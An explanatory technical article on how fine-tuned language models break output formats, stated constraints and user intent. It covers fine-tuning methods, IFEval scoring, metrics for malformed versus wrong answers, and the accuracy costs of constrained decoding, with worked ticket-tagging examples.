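# How fine-tuned language models fail to follow task instructions: format errors and departures from user intent

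## What fine-tuning changes and what following an instruction requires

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it for one job. Companies and researchers fine-tune models to extract fields from documents, label texts, call software tools or answer questions in a single domain. A fine-tuned model may be able to answer correctly and still break the required format, ignore a condition the user set, or perform its usual task when the user asked for a different one. Most controlled experiments on these failures use open models (those whose weights anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

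### One ticket, three failures

Suppose a company fine-tunes a small model to tag support tickets. Each answer has to be a JSON object, JSON being a plain-text notation for data that programs can read. The object has two fields: `category`, which must be billing, delivery, account or other, and `reason`, a short text. The company writes these rules down as a schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and values an output may contain. The prompt adds one more rule, that the reason may run to at most eight words. A customer writes, "I cancelled on 3 March and you still charged my card on the 15th." A good answer would be:

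`{"category": "billing", "reason": "charged after cancelling the subscription"}`

Suppose the model produces the same text without the closing brace. The label is right and a person would understand it, but the receiving program cannot parse it, so the ticket isn't sent anywhere. This is a failure of format compliance. The answer is a malformed output, meaning one that the program cannot parse or that breaks the schema.

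On another run the output is valid JSON and fits the schema, but the reason, "the customer cancelled on 3 March but the card was charged on the 15th", is too long at fourteen words. This error lowers constraint satisfaction, the share of stated, checkable requirements that an answer meets. Whether a requirement counts as format or constraint depends on what the company put in the schema. If the schema had included a length limit, the long reason would count as malformed.

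Then a manager pastes in the ticket and asks for a summary to send to the account team. The model returns the same tag that was a good answer above. The tag parses, fits the schema, gives a five-word reason and has the correct category, so it would pass every automatic check the company wrote for tags, but it isn't the summary the manager asked for. Intent adherence means doing the task the user asked for, even when it differs from the task the model was trained on. A test set made up only of tagging requests would never catch this failure.

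Getting the ticket wrong is different from all three. Task accuracy is the share of answers whose content is right, regardless of format. A model can lose accuracy while keeping everything else, as the last row below shows.

| Answer | Parses and fits the schema | Reason within eight words | Does the requested task | Category right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brace missing | no | yes | yes | yes |
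| Fourteen-word reason | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Tag in place of a summary | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "delivery" for a billing complaint | yes | yes | yes | no |

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits an instruction into a task *t* and one or more output constraints *c* that a program can verify. The fourteen-word reason breaks *c*, while the unwanted tag fails at the task *t*. The second failure is much harder to detect by program, because detecting it requires working out what the user wanted.

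### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. Chat models also just continue a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*.

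Pre-training on a huge corpus yields a base model, which continues text in whatever way the corpus makes likely. Given a customer's complaint, a base model might well write a second complaint. Developers change this with instruction tuning, in which they collect pairs of an instruction and a good completion and train the model to produce the completion when given the instruction. Companies usually start their own, narrower fine-tuning from the resulting model.

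A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and a chat template turns the list into a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face warns that two models tuned from the same base can use different templates. In the widely used layout that PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documents, each turn consists of an opening marker, the name of the role (system, user or assistant), the message and a closing marker. For the ticket tagger, the system turn would hold the tagging rules and the user turn the complaint. The template then opens an empty assistant turn, which the model continues. The eight-word limit therefore reaches the model only as tokens earlier in the sequence. Whether it affects the answer depends on what training has taught the model to do with tokens like those.

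### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example answers, token by token. Write $I$ for the instruction with its template tokens and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the tokens of the example answer. The loss that training reduces, as Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, sets it out, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(c_j \mid I, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}),$$

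where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01. The sum runs over the answer alone, so the model conditions on the prompt but gets no training in writing it.

Every answer token has equal weight in this sum. In the ticket data, the braces, quotation marks and field names recur in each example and make up a large share of the terms, while the category accounts for one or two per example. The sum covers only requests in the data, so if all the examples are tagging requests, the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to a request for a summary. The model might still summarise as it did before fine-tuning, or it might show format specialization, which means answering unrelated requests in the form of the training answers.

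Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and each new job then needs its own copy of the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, avoids this. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},$$

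with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. (In practice a constant also scales the product $BA$.) A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file to save for each job from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 on two of the matrix types in each layer. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model begins exactly where the starting model stood. Afterwards an engineer can add $BA$ into the weights or subtract it again, and one server can hold a ticket tagger, a translator and the untouched original on top of a single set of frozen weights.

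LoRA makes this saving with little loss in learning, at least at the scale of most fine-tuning jobs. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction data sets but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could store. To match full fine-tuning, the adapters had to cover all the layers, where the original work had adapted only the attention matrices. The learning rate also mattered, and the best one was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. These comparisons measured how well the models learned the new material, not how much of their earlier ability they retained.

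### Rewards from a checker

SFT needs example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only prompts and a program that can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the method its name. Earlier reinforcement learning for chat models scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. RLVR puts a checking function $v(x, y)$ in its place, which takes the prompt $x$ and the model's answer $y$ and returns a fixed reward if the answer passes and zero if it does not. Training then maximises

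$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which this literature calls the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually of the model as it was when the reinforcement learning began. The second term is a leash. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's, averaged over text that the first model writes:

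$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

It is zero when the two models behave identically. A larger $\beta$ makes drifting away from the reference more expensive.

For the ticket tagger, $v$ could parse the JSON, compare it with the schema, count the words in the reason and look up the correct category. Such a checker rewards only the properties that someone has programmed it to check. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half ordinary instructions with checkable constraints.

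The objective leaves open how to turn scores into changes of weights. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a further network, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Many later studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO drops the extra network and compares the model's answers with each other. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each one an advantage:

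$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If the model samples eight tags for the complaint above, and two pass the check and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes every token of the passing answers more likely and every token of the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It does not identify which token caused a failure, so if an answer fails because of a missing brace, the update pushes down the correct word "billing" just as much. The KL term keeps the steps small, as does a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move an answer's probability far from its value at the time of sampling.

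Because answers are compared within their group, a prompt provides no training signal when all its answers get the same score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that equal scores reduce the advantages to zero, however many of the answers are wrong. For example, a tagger that never closes its braces would get no training signal to close them.

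### On-policy and off-policy training

SFT and RLVR also differ in whose text the model learns from. Training is on-policy when the current model has just produced the text, and off-policy when the text comes from another source, such as support staff or a larger model. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where players get feedback on their own moves but only once per game. It compares off-policy imitation to watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions that a novice will rarely reach. SFT on staff-written tags gives the model a target at every token, while RLVR gives it one score for a whole answer.

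Sources differ on what to call text that the model wrote before training started. *DeepSeekMath* classes samples from the initial model as offline data and reserves "online" for samples from the model as it changes during training. Thinking Machines put "on-policy" in quotation marks when describing chat answers that they sampled from the starting model and mixed into later training. By the stricter definition, such answers are off-policy, though they are much closer to the model's usual output than text written by a person or a different model.

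### IFEval and its scoring

Most studies of fine-tuning and instruction following report a score on one benchmark, IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify. Some set a length in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid certain keywords, ban commas, require all capitals, specify the closing phrase, or set the number of bullet points. One requires the entire output to be JSON but doesn't specify any fields, so it is a far weaker test than the ticket schema.

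Zhou and colleagues made the 541 prompts by adding one to three such instructions, chosen at random, to a base prompt. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand. Inspect Evals' *IFEval* gives the example of a request for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III of Tripoli in more than 300 words, without commas and with at least three highlighted sections. An answer that meets two of these three conditions scores zero at the prompt level, where all must be met, and two out of three at the instruction level, where each counts separately.

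Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which wrongly fails some answers. For example, a model told to end an email with a set phrase may put the phrase in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then make the string match fail. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the answer, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, any combination of these, or nothing, and passes the answer if any version passes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this passes some answers that should fail, since deleting a line can bring an overlong text under its word limit, and they use the loose score to complement the strict one.

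The strict score is more informative for output that a program has to read. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of an answer that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON. This answer passes the loose test but fails the strict one, and the company's ticket parser would fail to parse it.

IFEval scores vary considerably with the variant used. For the same set of GPT-4 answers from 2023, Zhou and colleagues measured 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. Inspect Evals averages all four into one number. *Tulu 3* labels its IFEval results "strict" in one table and gives the setting as "loose" in another, so comparing scores across papers requires checking which variant each one used.

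A high score under any variant shows that a model satisfies constraints of these 25 types, but developers can train models on the same types, so Pyatkin's group built IFBench from 58 new ones. The checks also ignore content. For one of the original prompts, the model must say, in fewer than 487 words, who built the first artificial ice rink. The program verifies only the length, so an answer naming the wrong man would pass. Some later evaluations also set a minimum standard for the answer as a whole. The one in *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, heavily repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it satisfies.

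## Malformed outputs and how to count them apart from wrong answers

A missing brace is the simplest way an answer can be malformed, though not the most common. In the receiving program, a parser normally turns the text into fields and values, and a validator then checks these against the schema. Checking rules that the schema leaves out takes extra code. The table gives an example of each main kind of error for the ticket tagger.

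| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Text that does not parse | `{"category": "billing" "reason": "charged twice"}` (no comma) | parser |
| Extra text or code fences | "Here is the tag:" in front of a correct object | parser |
| Missing field | `{"category": "billing"}` | validator |
| Wrongly typed field | `{"category": ["billing"], "reason": "charged twice"}` | validator |
| Value outside the allowed set | `{"category": "refund", "reason": "charged twice"}` | validator |
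| Bad escaping | `{"category": "other", "reason": "cannot open C:\sales"}` | parser, usually |
| Truncation | `{"category": "billing", "reason": "charged aft` | parser |
| Rule outside the schema | `{"billing": 0.6, "delivery": 0.3, "account": 0.1, "other": 0.1}`, where the weights must sum to 1 | extra code |

Code fences are lines of three backticks that mark a block of code in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. They make JSON easier to read on a chat screen, but a JSON parser rejects them. They are also hard to prevent with instructions. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building a mobile app around a small model that runs on the phone, reports fences in most early answers and in roughly 20–30% of answers after the developers banned them in the prompt.

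When the model in the same app from *Less Is More* was told to answer in another language, it translated the field names too. It wrote "palabra" where the program looked for "word", so the program could not find the field.

Escaping errors are less visible. In JSON, a backslash starts a code for a special character, such as `\n` for a new line. There is no code `\s`, so the parser rejects the file path in the table. But `\f` is a valid code for an old printer command, so the formula `\frac{1}{2}`, written with a single backslash, parses without error. The program then receives a control character followed by `rac{1}{2}`.

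In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) sorted the failures among 3,997 answers from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models by type of error. The prompts stated the schema, but nothing forced the models to follow it. Of the 1,126 failures, 60.5% began with a code fence, 23.4% had text over a length limit and 11.2% had an identifier that broke a required pattern. These shares mostly reflect one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the failures and put code fences around all 475 of its first attempts. GPT-4o usually failed by returning the schema itself instead of an answer that fitted it. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed at similar rates, between 13.6% and 16.0%, but each had a different main error, so an engineer could not tell what to fix from the rate alone.

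One answer can also contain several errors, and the first can hide the rest. When Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced answers, only 48.0% passed validation. Nearly all the others had text that was too long. The error message sent back to the model for a retry included only the parsing problem and did not cover the length violation until a later attempt.

### Parse rate, validity and two kinds of accuracy

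The parse rate is the share of answers that the parser can read. Schema validity is the share that parse and also satisfy the schema, so it can never exceed the parse rate. Output accuracy is the share that are both valid and right, whereas task accuracy ignores the format. For $n$ answers, let $V_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is valid and 0 if not, and let $C_i$ be 1 if its content is right and 0 if not. Then

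$$\text{validity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i, \qquad \text{task accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_i, \qquad \text{output accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i C_i.$$

A high parse rate is weak evidence that outputs are valid. Masciari, Orlando and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?*, asked eight open models for JSON and found that 99.0% of the outputs parsed, but the score for containing the required keys averaged only 80.2%. When they asked for TOON, a compact notation that the models had to learn from the prompt, only 63.0% of the outputs parsed in the runs paired with JSON.

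Validity is weak evidence that the content is correct. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from text into a given schema. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% matched the reference answer in every field, and 82.5% of individual field values were right. The scoring is harsh, since it marks "United States" wrong where the reference has "American" and gives no credit for correct list items in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also work for a company that ranks its own model in the benchmark, although the gap between validity and correct values appears for all 21 models.

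Validity also depends on how strict the schema is. Verma rechecked 178 stored answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with higher length limits, and the number that failed dropped from 28 to 10, although the text of the answers was the same.

### Two models, two parsers and 1,000 tickets

To measure task accuracy, an evaluator has to read the content of malformed answers somehow. A strict parser accepts only what the format allows. A lenient parser first tries to repair the answer, for example by deleting fences or adding a missing brace. Suppose a company compares two ticket taggers on the same 1,000 tickets, and the lenient parser manages to read every answer. (The counts are invented.)

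| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 660 | 840 |
| Valid but wrong | 40 | 140 |
| Malformed but right | 240 | 10 |
| Malformed and wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Task accuracy, lenient parser | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Schema validity | 70.0% | 98.0% |
| Output accuracy, strict parser | 66.0% | 84.0% |

Model A wins by five points with the lenient parser and loses by eighteen with the strict one. Which result matters depends on the program that will receive the tags. If it repairs answers in the same way as the lenient parser, the company should choose A. If it doesn't, it won't be able to use A's answers for 300 of every thousand tickets. An evaluator who drops the malformed answers gets a third result, 94.3% for A (660 of 700) against 85.7% for B (840 of 980). A's lead grows to 8.6 points because this calculation leaves out its 300 malformed answers.

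It is tempting to calculate output accuracy by multiplying task accuracy by validity. For model A this gives 0.90 × 0.70 = 63.0%, but the true figure is 66.0%. The exact relation is

$$\text{output accuracy} = \text{validity} \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{valid}).$$

The last factor equals task accuracy only if valid answers are right as often as answers overall. Model A is right in 94.3% of its valid answers and 80.0% of its malformed ones, perhaps because difficult tickets cause both kinds of error. With the same totals of 900 right and 700 valid, output accuracy could range from 60%, if all 100 wrong answers were valid, to 70%, if all of them were malformed. An evaluator therefore has to count the answers that are both valid and right.

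In real data, format errors and wrong answers can be far from independent. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested a fact-checking model with a strict parser, which rejected 58.3% of its answers, mostly because the model added a paragraph of reasoning after the JSON label. A relaxed parser, which searched for the label anywhere in the text, rejected only 1.9%. With the relaxed parser, accuracy rose from 47.83% to 72.55% on true claims that negation had made false, but fell from 79.05% to 71.50% on claims that stayed true. If the strict figures had counted every rejected answer as wrong, accuracy could not have fallen, because reading more answers could only have added correct ones. The strict figures must have been calculated some other way, such as by leaving out rejected answers.

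Lenient parsing can also introduce errors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same set of answers to mathematics problems. A strict rule, which looked for a marked final-answer line, found 1,159 correct answers, and a rule that took the last number in the text found 1,192. A looser set of patterns found only 720, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. Stripping fences can fail in a similar way, because a code block inside the outer fence can close that fence too early. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of 4,179 prompts, found that such boundary errors were widespread across nine models.

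### "When Correct Isn't Usable"

The widest gap between task accuracy and output accuracy comes from a study of prompting, not fine-tuning. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models solved 1,319 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 5,000 harder problems from the MATH benchmark. An answer was valid only if it was a JSON object with `reasoning` and `answer` fields. For task accuracy, a fallback parser looked for the answer anywhere in the output.

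The baseline prompt contained only the problem, with no format guidance. With it, the three models reached 77% to 85% task accuracy on GSM8K but 0% output accuracy, because none of them answers a word problem in JSON unless asked. The 0% is therefore not evidence that the models disobeyed an instruction.

The other conditions are more informative. Galeone and colleagues wrote the reference prompt, a short request for a JSON object with the two fields, without looking at any model's output. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar at each step of generation. The last column gives results for AloLab, the study's own prompt optimiser. The researchers added GPT-4o to see whether the pattern held for a larger commercial model. All figures are output accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent.

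| Model | Reference prompt | Constrained decoding | Both together | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 52.5 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 32.8 | 46.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | not tested | not tested | 95.2 |

Gemma and GPT-4o both scored zero under the reference prompt because they put a code fence around every JSON object. The fallback parser found the right answer in 88.4% of Gemma's outputs and 95.7% of GPT-4o's. Constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as the baseline and still scored poorly. But the prompts in both constrained conditions left the format entirely to the grammar, so these figures don't show how well constrained decoding works when the prompt also describes the fields clearly.

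AloLab revises a prompt in a loop. The target model answers practice problems with the current prompt, and a program scores each answer for validity and correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for recurring failures and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, the version that scored best on separate validation problems is used in the test. Five such runs for one model and one benchmark took about 5,000 to 10,000 calls to the target model and 30 calls to Claude. With the chosen prompts, GSM8K answers took 0.71 to 1.06 times as long as with the baseline prompt. When Galeone and colleagues used the weaker Claude 3 Haiku to rewrite the prompts instead of Sonnet 4.5, Llama's average fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%.

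For Gemma, the decisive change was a line telling the model to output raw JSON with no code blocks, which an engineer who had read a few outputs could have written by hand. Removing the fences in the receiving program might have worked about as well, since the lenient scores of 88.4% and 95.7% are slightly higher than those the optimised prompts achieved. The case for the optimiser is stronger on MATH. The reference prompt suggested writing formulas in LaTeX, which is full of backslashes, and only 47.4% of Llama's answers were valid. AloLab switched to plain notation such as `sqrt(5)`, which raised validity to 77.9% and output accuracy from 8.5% to 39.0%. It was less dependable with Qwen, which doubled its backslashes in two of its five MATH runs in a way the answer checker did not recognise, leaving output accuracy near zero.

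### Medical notes and soft labels

The same errors turn up outside mathematics. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on five fictional medical notes written by two practising doctors. Each answer had to be a JSON object with the full note, the diagnoses and the matching billing codes. DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 consistently added code fences, and gpt-oss sometimes did. Some answers included remarks outside the JSON, and two from Llama 3.2 lacked several commas. Only Mistral returned the right structure every time.

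Hartnett and colleagues then switched on a structured-output mode, which enforces the schema during generation. The flawed JSON disappeared, but gpt-oss stopped returning anything, and DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 copied the notes less faithfully than before. Measuring validity only among returned answers would have shown the improvement and missed these failures. The content was much worse than the format, with correct codes in only 3 of 25 answers in the test without worked examples. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 filled the list of codes with the single letters "I", "E" and "A", which is valid JSON. The study illustrates these failures, but 25 answers are too few to estimate how common they are.

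In the second case, the model broke a rule about numbers. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict how human annotators would split over a label. Such a prediction, called a soft label, gives each possible rating a weight, and the weights must sum to 1. When the model had to give a single label for each annotator, all its answers complied with the format on all four data sets. So did all its soft labels for a yes-or-no question about irony. But on a data set with eleven possible ratings, from −5 to 5, only 86.2% of the soft labels complied. The JSON was correct, but the weights often did not sum to exactly 1.

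JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, can require each weight to be a number between 0 and 1 but cannot require the weights to add up to a particular total. The evaluator has to write that check separately and decide how exact it should be. Computers round decimal fractions, so adding 0.1 ten times in standard floating-point arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999, and a check without some tolerance would reject ten equal weights. A program could make the output usable by dividing the weights by their total, but the evaluator should still record that the model broke the rule.

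Ruiz and colleagues also tried enforcing the structure during generation, but the model sometimes produced newlines until it reached the token limit. The grammar allowed these newlines because JSON permits any amount of blank space between its elements. The team dropped the constraint, which would not have fixed the sums anyway because the grammar could not do addition.

### Format failures that look like reasoning failures

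A strict accuracy score counts both malformed answers and miscalculations as errors, which can mislead researchers who compare training methods. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on different combinations of reward functions and tested them on GSM8K. When the number had to appear inside a particular tag, a model trained on three rewards scored 58.5% and one trained on a larger combination scored 66.0%. With a parser that also accepted the number elsewhere in the text, they scored 67.7% and 67.3%, so the larger combination's apparent advantage in reasoning came from how the models wrote the tag.

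Stronger models also produce malformed outputs. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes a competition built on linguistics-olympiad problems. Scoring compares answers with the solution by position, so one missing line can misalign every answer after it. The paper reports that light repair of the outputs raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 points and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0.

A more careful practice is to report how many answers broke the format alongside the accuracy score. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a study of long, repetitive tasks. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total inside a pair of answer tags. Even the best open model in their main comparison, with 32 billion parameters, stayed correct through 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs. To check whether the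 models were failing at the task or at the format, they tracked the format-failure fraction, the share of samples with missing tags or something other than a whole number inside them.

The fraction was generally low, around 0.1. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which wrote its working inside the tags, as in `39 + 51 = 90`. A lenient parser could have accepted the 90, but the experiment was meant to test models without written working, and accepting such answers would have given Qwen3 help that the other models did not have. In a variant with ten words per turn, the fraction for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose to 1.0 once the conversation filled its context window, the maximum length of text it can process. A reader who saw only the accuracy score might then conclude that the model could no longer add.

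A fraction of 0.1 limits how much format errors can explain on any single turn. If accuracy on that turn is 60% and malformed answers count as wrong, perfect formatting could raise it to 70% at most. The limit is much weaker for whole runs. If a random tenth of the samples broke the format on each turn, only about 21% would get through 15 turns without a format error ($0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$), so the low fraction alone does not rule out format errors as a large part of the decline. Another experiment in the study gives stronger evidence against that explanation. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with correctly formatted ones and varied how many of the totals were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose, although the format of the history stayed the same.

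Evaluators can count format errors separately from wrong answers while keeping a strict score. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses only strict parsing for its benchmark results. When a response fails, a lenient parser searches it for a likely answer and compares that with the correct one, to estimate whether the model got the problem wrong or only the format.

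## What requiring a format costs in accuracy

Models often solve fewer problems when they must answer in a set format than when they can answer in ordinary prose. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measure the loss as

$$\text{format tax} = A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{format}},$$

where $A_{\text{free}}$ is accuracy with free-form answers and $A_{\text{format}}$ is accuracy on the same questions when the model has to use a format. A negative tax means that the format helped. Both terms should be task accuracy, because in output accuracy a stray code fence would look like bad arithmetic.

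A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, or ask for it and also enforce it with constrained decoding. The tax under enforcement therefore has two parts:

$$A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{forced}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{asked}})}_{\text{cost of the prompt}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{asked}} - A_{\text{forced}})}_{\text{cost of the decoder}}.$$

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) made the loss widely known by reporting that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. Critics objected that the comparison was unfair, and researchers still disagree about how much of the reported loss the format itself causes.

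### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding works on one token at a time. The model computes its usual probability for every token in its vocabulary. A grammar engine, which keeps track of the answer so far, lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid answer. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, scales up the rest until they sum to 1, and picks the next token from them. If $h$ stands for the prompt plus the answer so far, and $A(h)$ for the permitted tokens, the new probability of a token $t$ is

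$$q(t \mid h) = \frac{p(t \mid h)\,\mathbf{1}[t \in A(h)]}{\alpha(h)}, \qquad \alpha(h) = \sum_{a \in A(h)} p(a \mid h).$$

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls the sum $\alpha(h)$ the feasible mass. It is the total probability that the model assigned to the permitted tokens before masking. If it is near 1, the mask changes almost nothing, but if it is 0.01, every permitted token becomes a hundred times as likely. Low values are common at the start of a JSON object, because a model that is about to write "The answer is" assigns very little probability to an opening brace.

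Masking can also push a model onto a poor continuation. Suppose the ticket tagger reads the complaint about a card charge after a cancellation and, left to itself, would most often write "accounting", which the schema doesn't list. (The numbers are invented.)

| Category written | No mask | Token-by-token mask | Share among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| accounting (not in the schema) | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
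| account | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| billing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

If "accounting" consists of the tokens `account` and `ing`, the mask blocks nothing at the first step, since `account` and `billing` are both valid beginnings. The model picks `account` with probability 0.60. The mask then blocks `ing`, leaving only the closing quotation mark. The software doesn't go back to change the first token, so a complaint about a charge goes to the team that handles accounts.

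The last column shows the target of grammar-aligned decoding, which keeps the model's own probabilities for whole answers and rescales them over the valid ones:

$$p_{\text{aligned}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{y' \text{ valid}} p(y')}.$$

Computing this exactly would require knowing, at every step, the total probability of all valid ways to finish, so practical methods approximate it by repeated sampling. The gap between the two distributions can be large. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a grammar for five-digit binary strings in which a string that starts with 0 may only continue with 0s. The grammar therefore accepts 17 strings, which are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model with no preference among strings should write 00000 one time in 17, but with masking it does so half the time.

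However, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot make a correct answer less likely, because it divides the probability of each valid answer by the product of the feasible masses along its path, none of which is greater than 1. In the table, "billing" keeps its 0.40. The proof assumes that the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same and that the grammar permits the correct answer. It also counts every answer outside the grammar as wrong, so task accuracy can still fall even though the proof holds for output accuracy. For example, someone who read "accounting" as a clumsy way to say "billing" would score the unmasked tagger at 95% and the masked one at 40%.

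Constrained decoding guarantees that a completed answer will satisfy the grammar, but not that its values will be correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested this on tool calls, counting a call as correct if it named the expected function and arguments. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3 8B, enforcement raised validity from 84.5% to 100% but accuracy only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

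Constrained decoding also does not guarantee that an answer will end, as the endless newlines in the soft-label experiment showed. Lee and colleagues found that only 92.2% of constrained answers were valid overall, and only 81.4% of constrained answers in LaTeX. Nguyen and colleagues found that 88.4% of one small model's constrained JSON answers to arithmetic problems parsed. Both studies capped the length of answers, so truncation is a likely cause of the failures.

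How much a format constraint slows generation depends heavily on the software. Galeone and colleagues reported constrained runs that took several times as long as their baseline, whereas *Inference for Reasoning Models* reported that a recent version of the vLLM engine ran only 1.05 to 1.27 times slower with a JSON grammar.

### The prompt's share and the decoder's share

Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models. The models answered 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). They answered in free form and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the mathematics problems, each format had a place for reasoning before the place for the answer.

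The free-form prompt stated only the task. The formatted prompts added the grammar, worked examples or both, and each was run once with ordinary decoding and once with a grammar mask. Both runs used the same prompt, so a difference in their results suggests that the mask had an effect. Lee and colleagues left out masking without format instructions because it produced incoherent text, which is consistent with the poor results Galeone's group got when the grammar alone specified the format.

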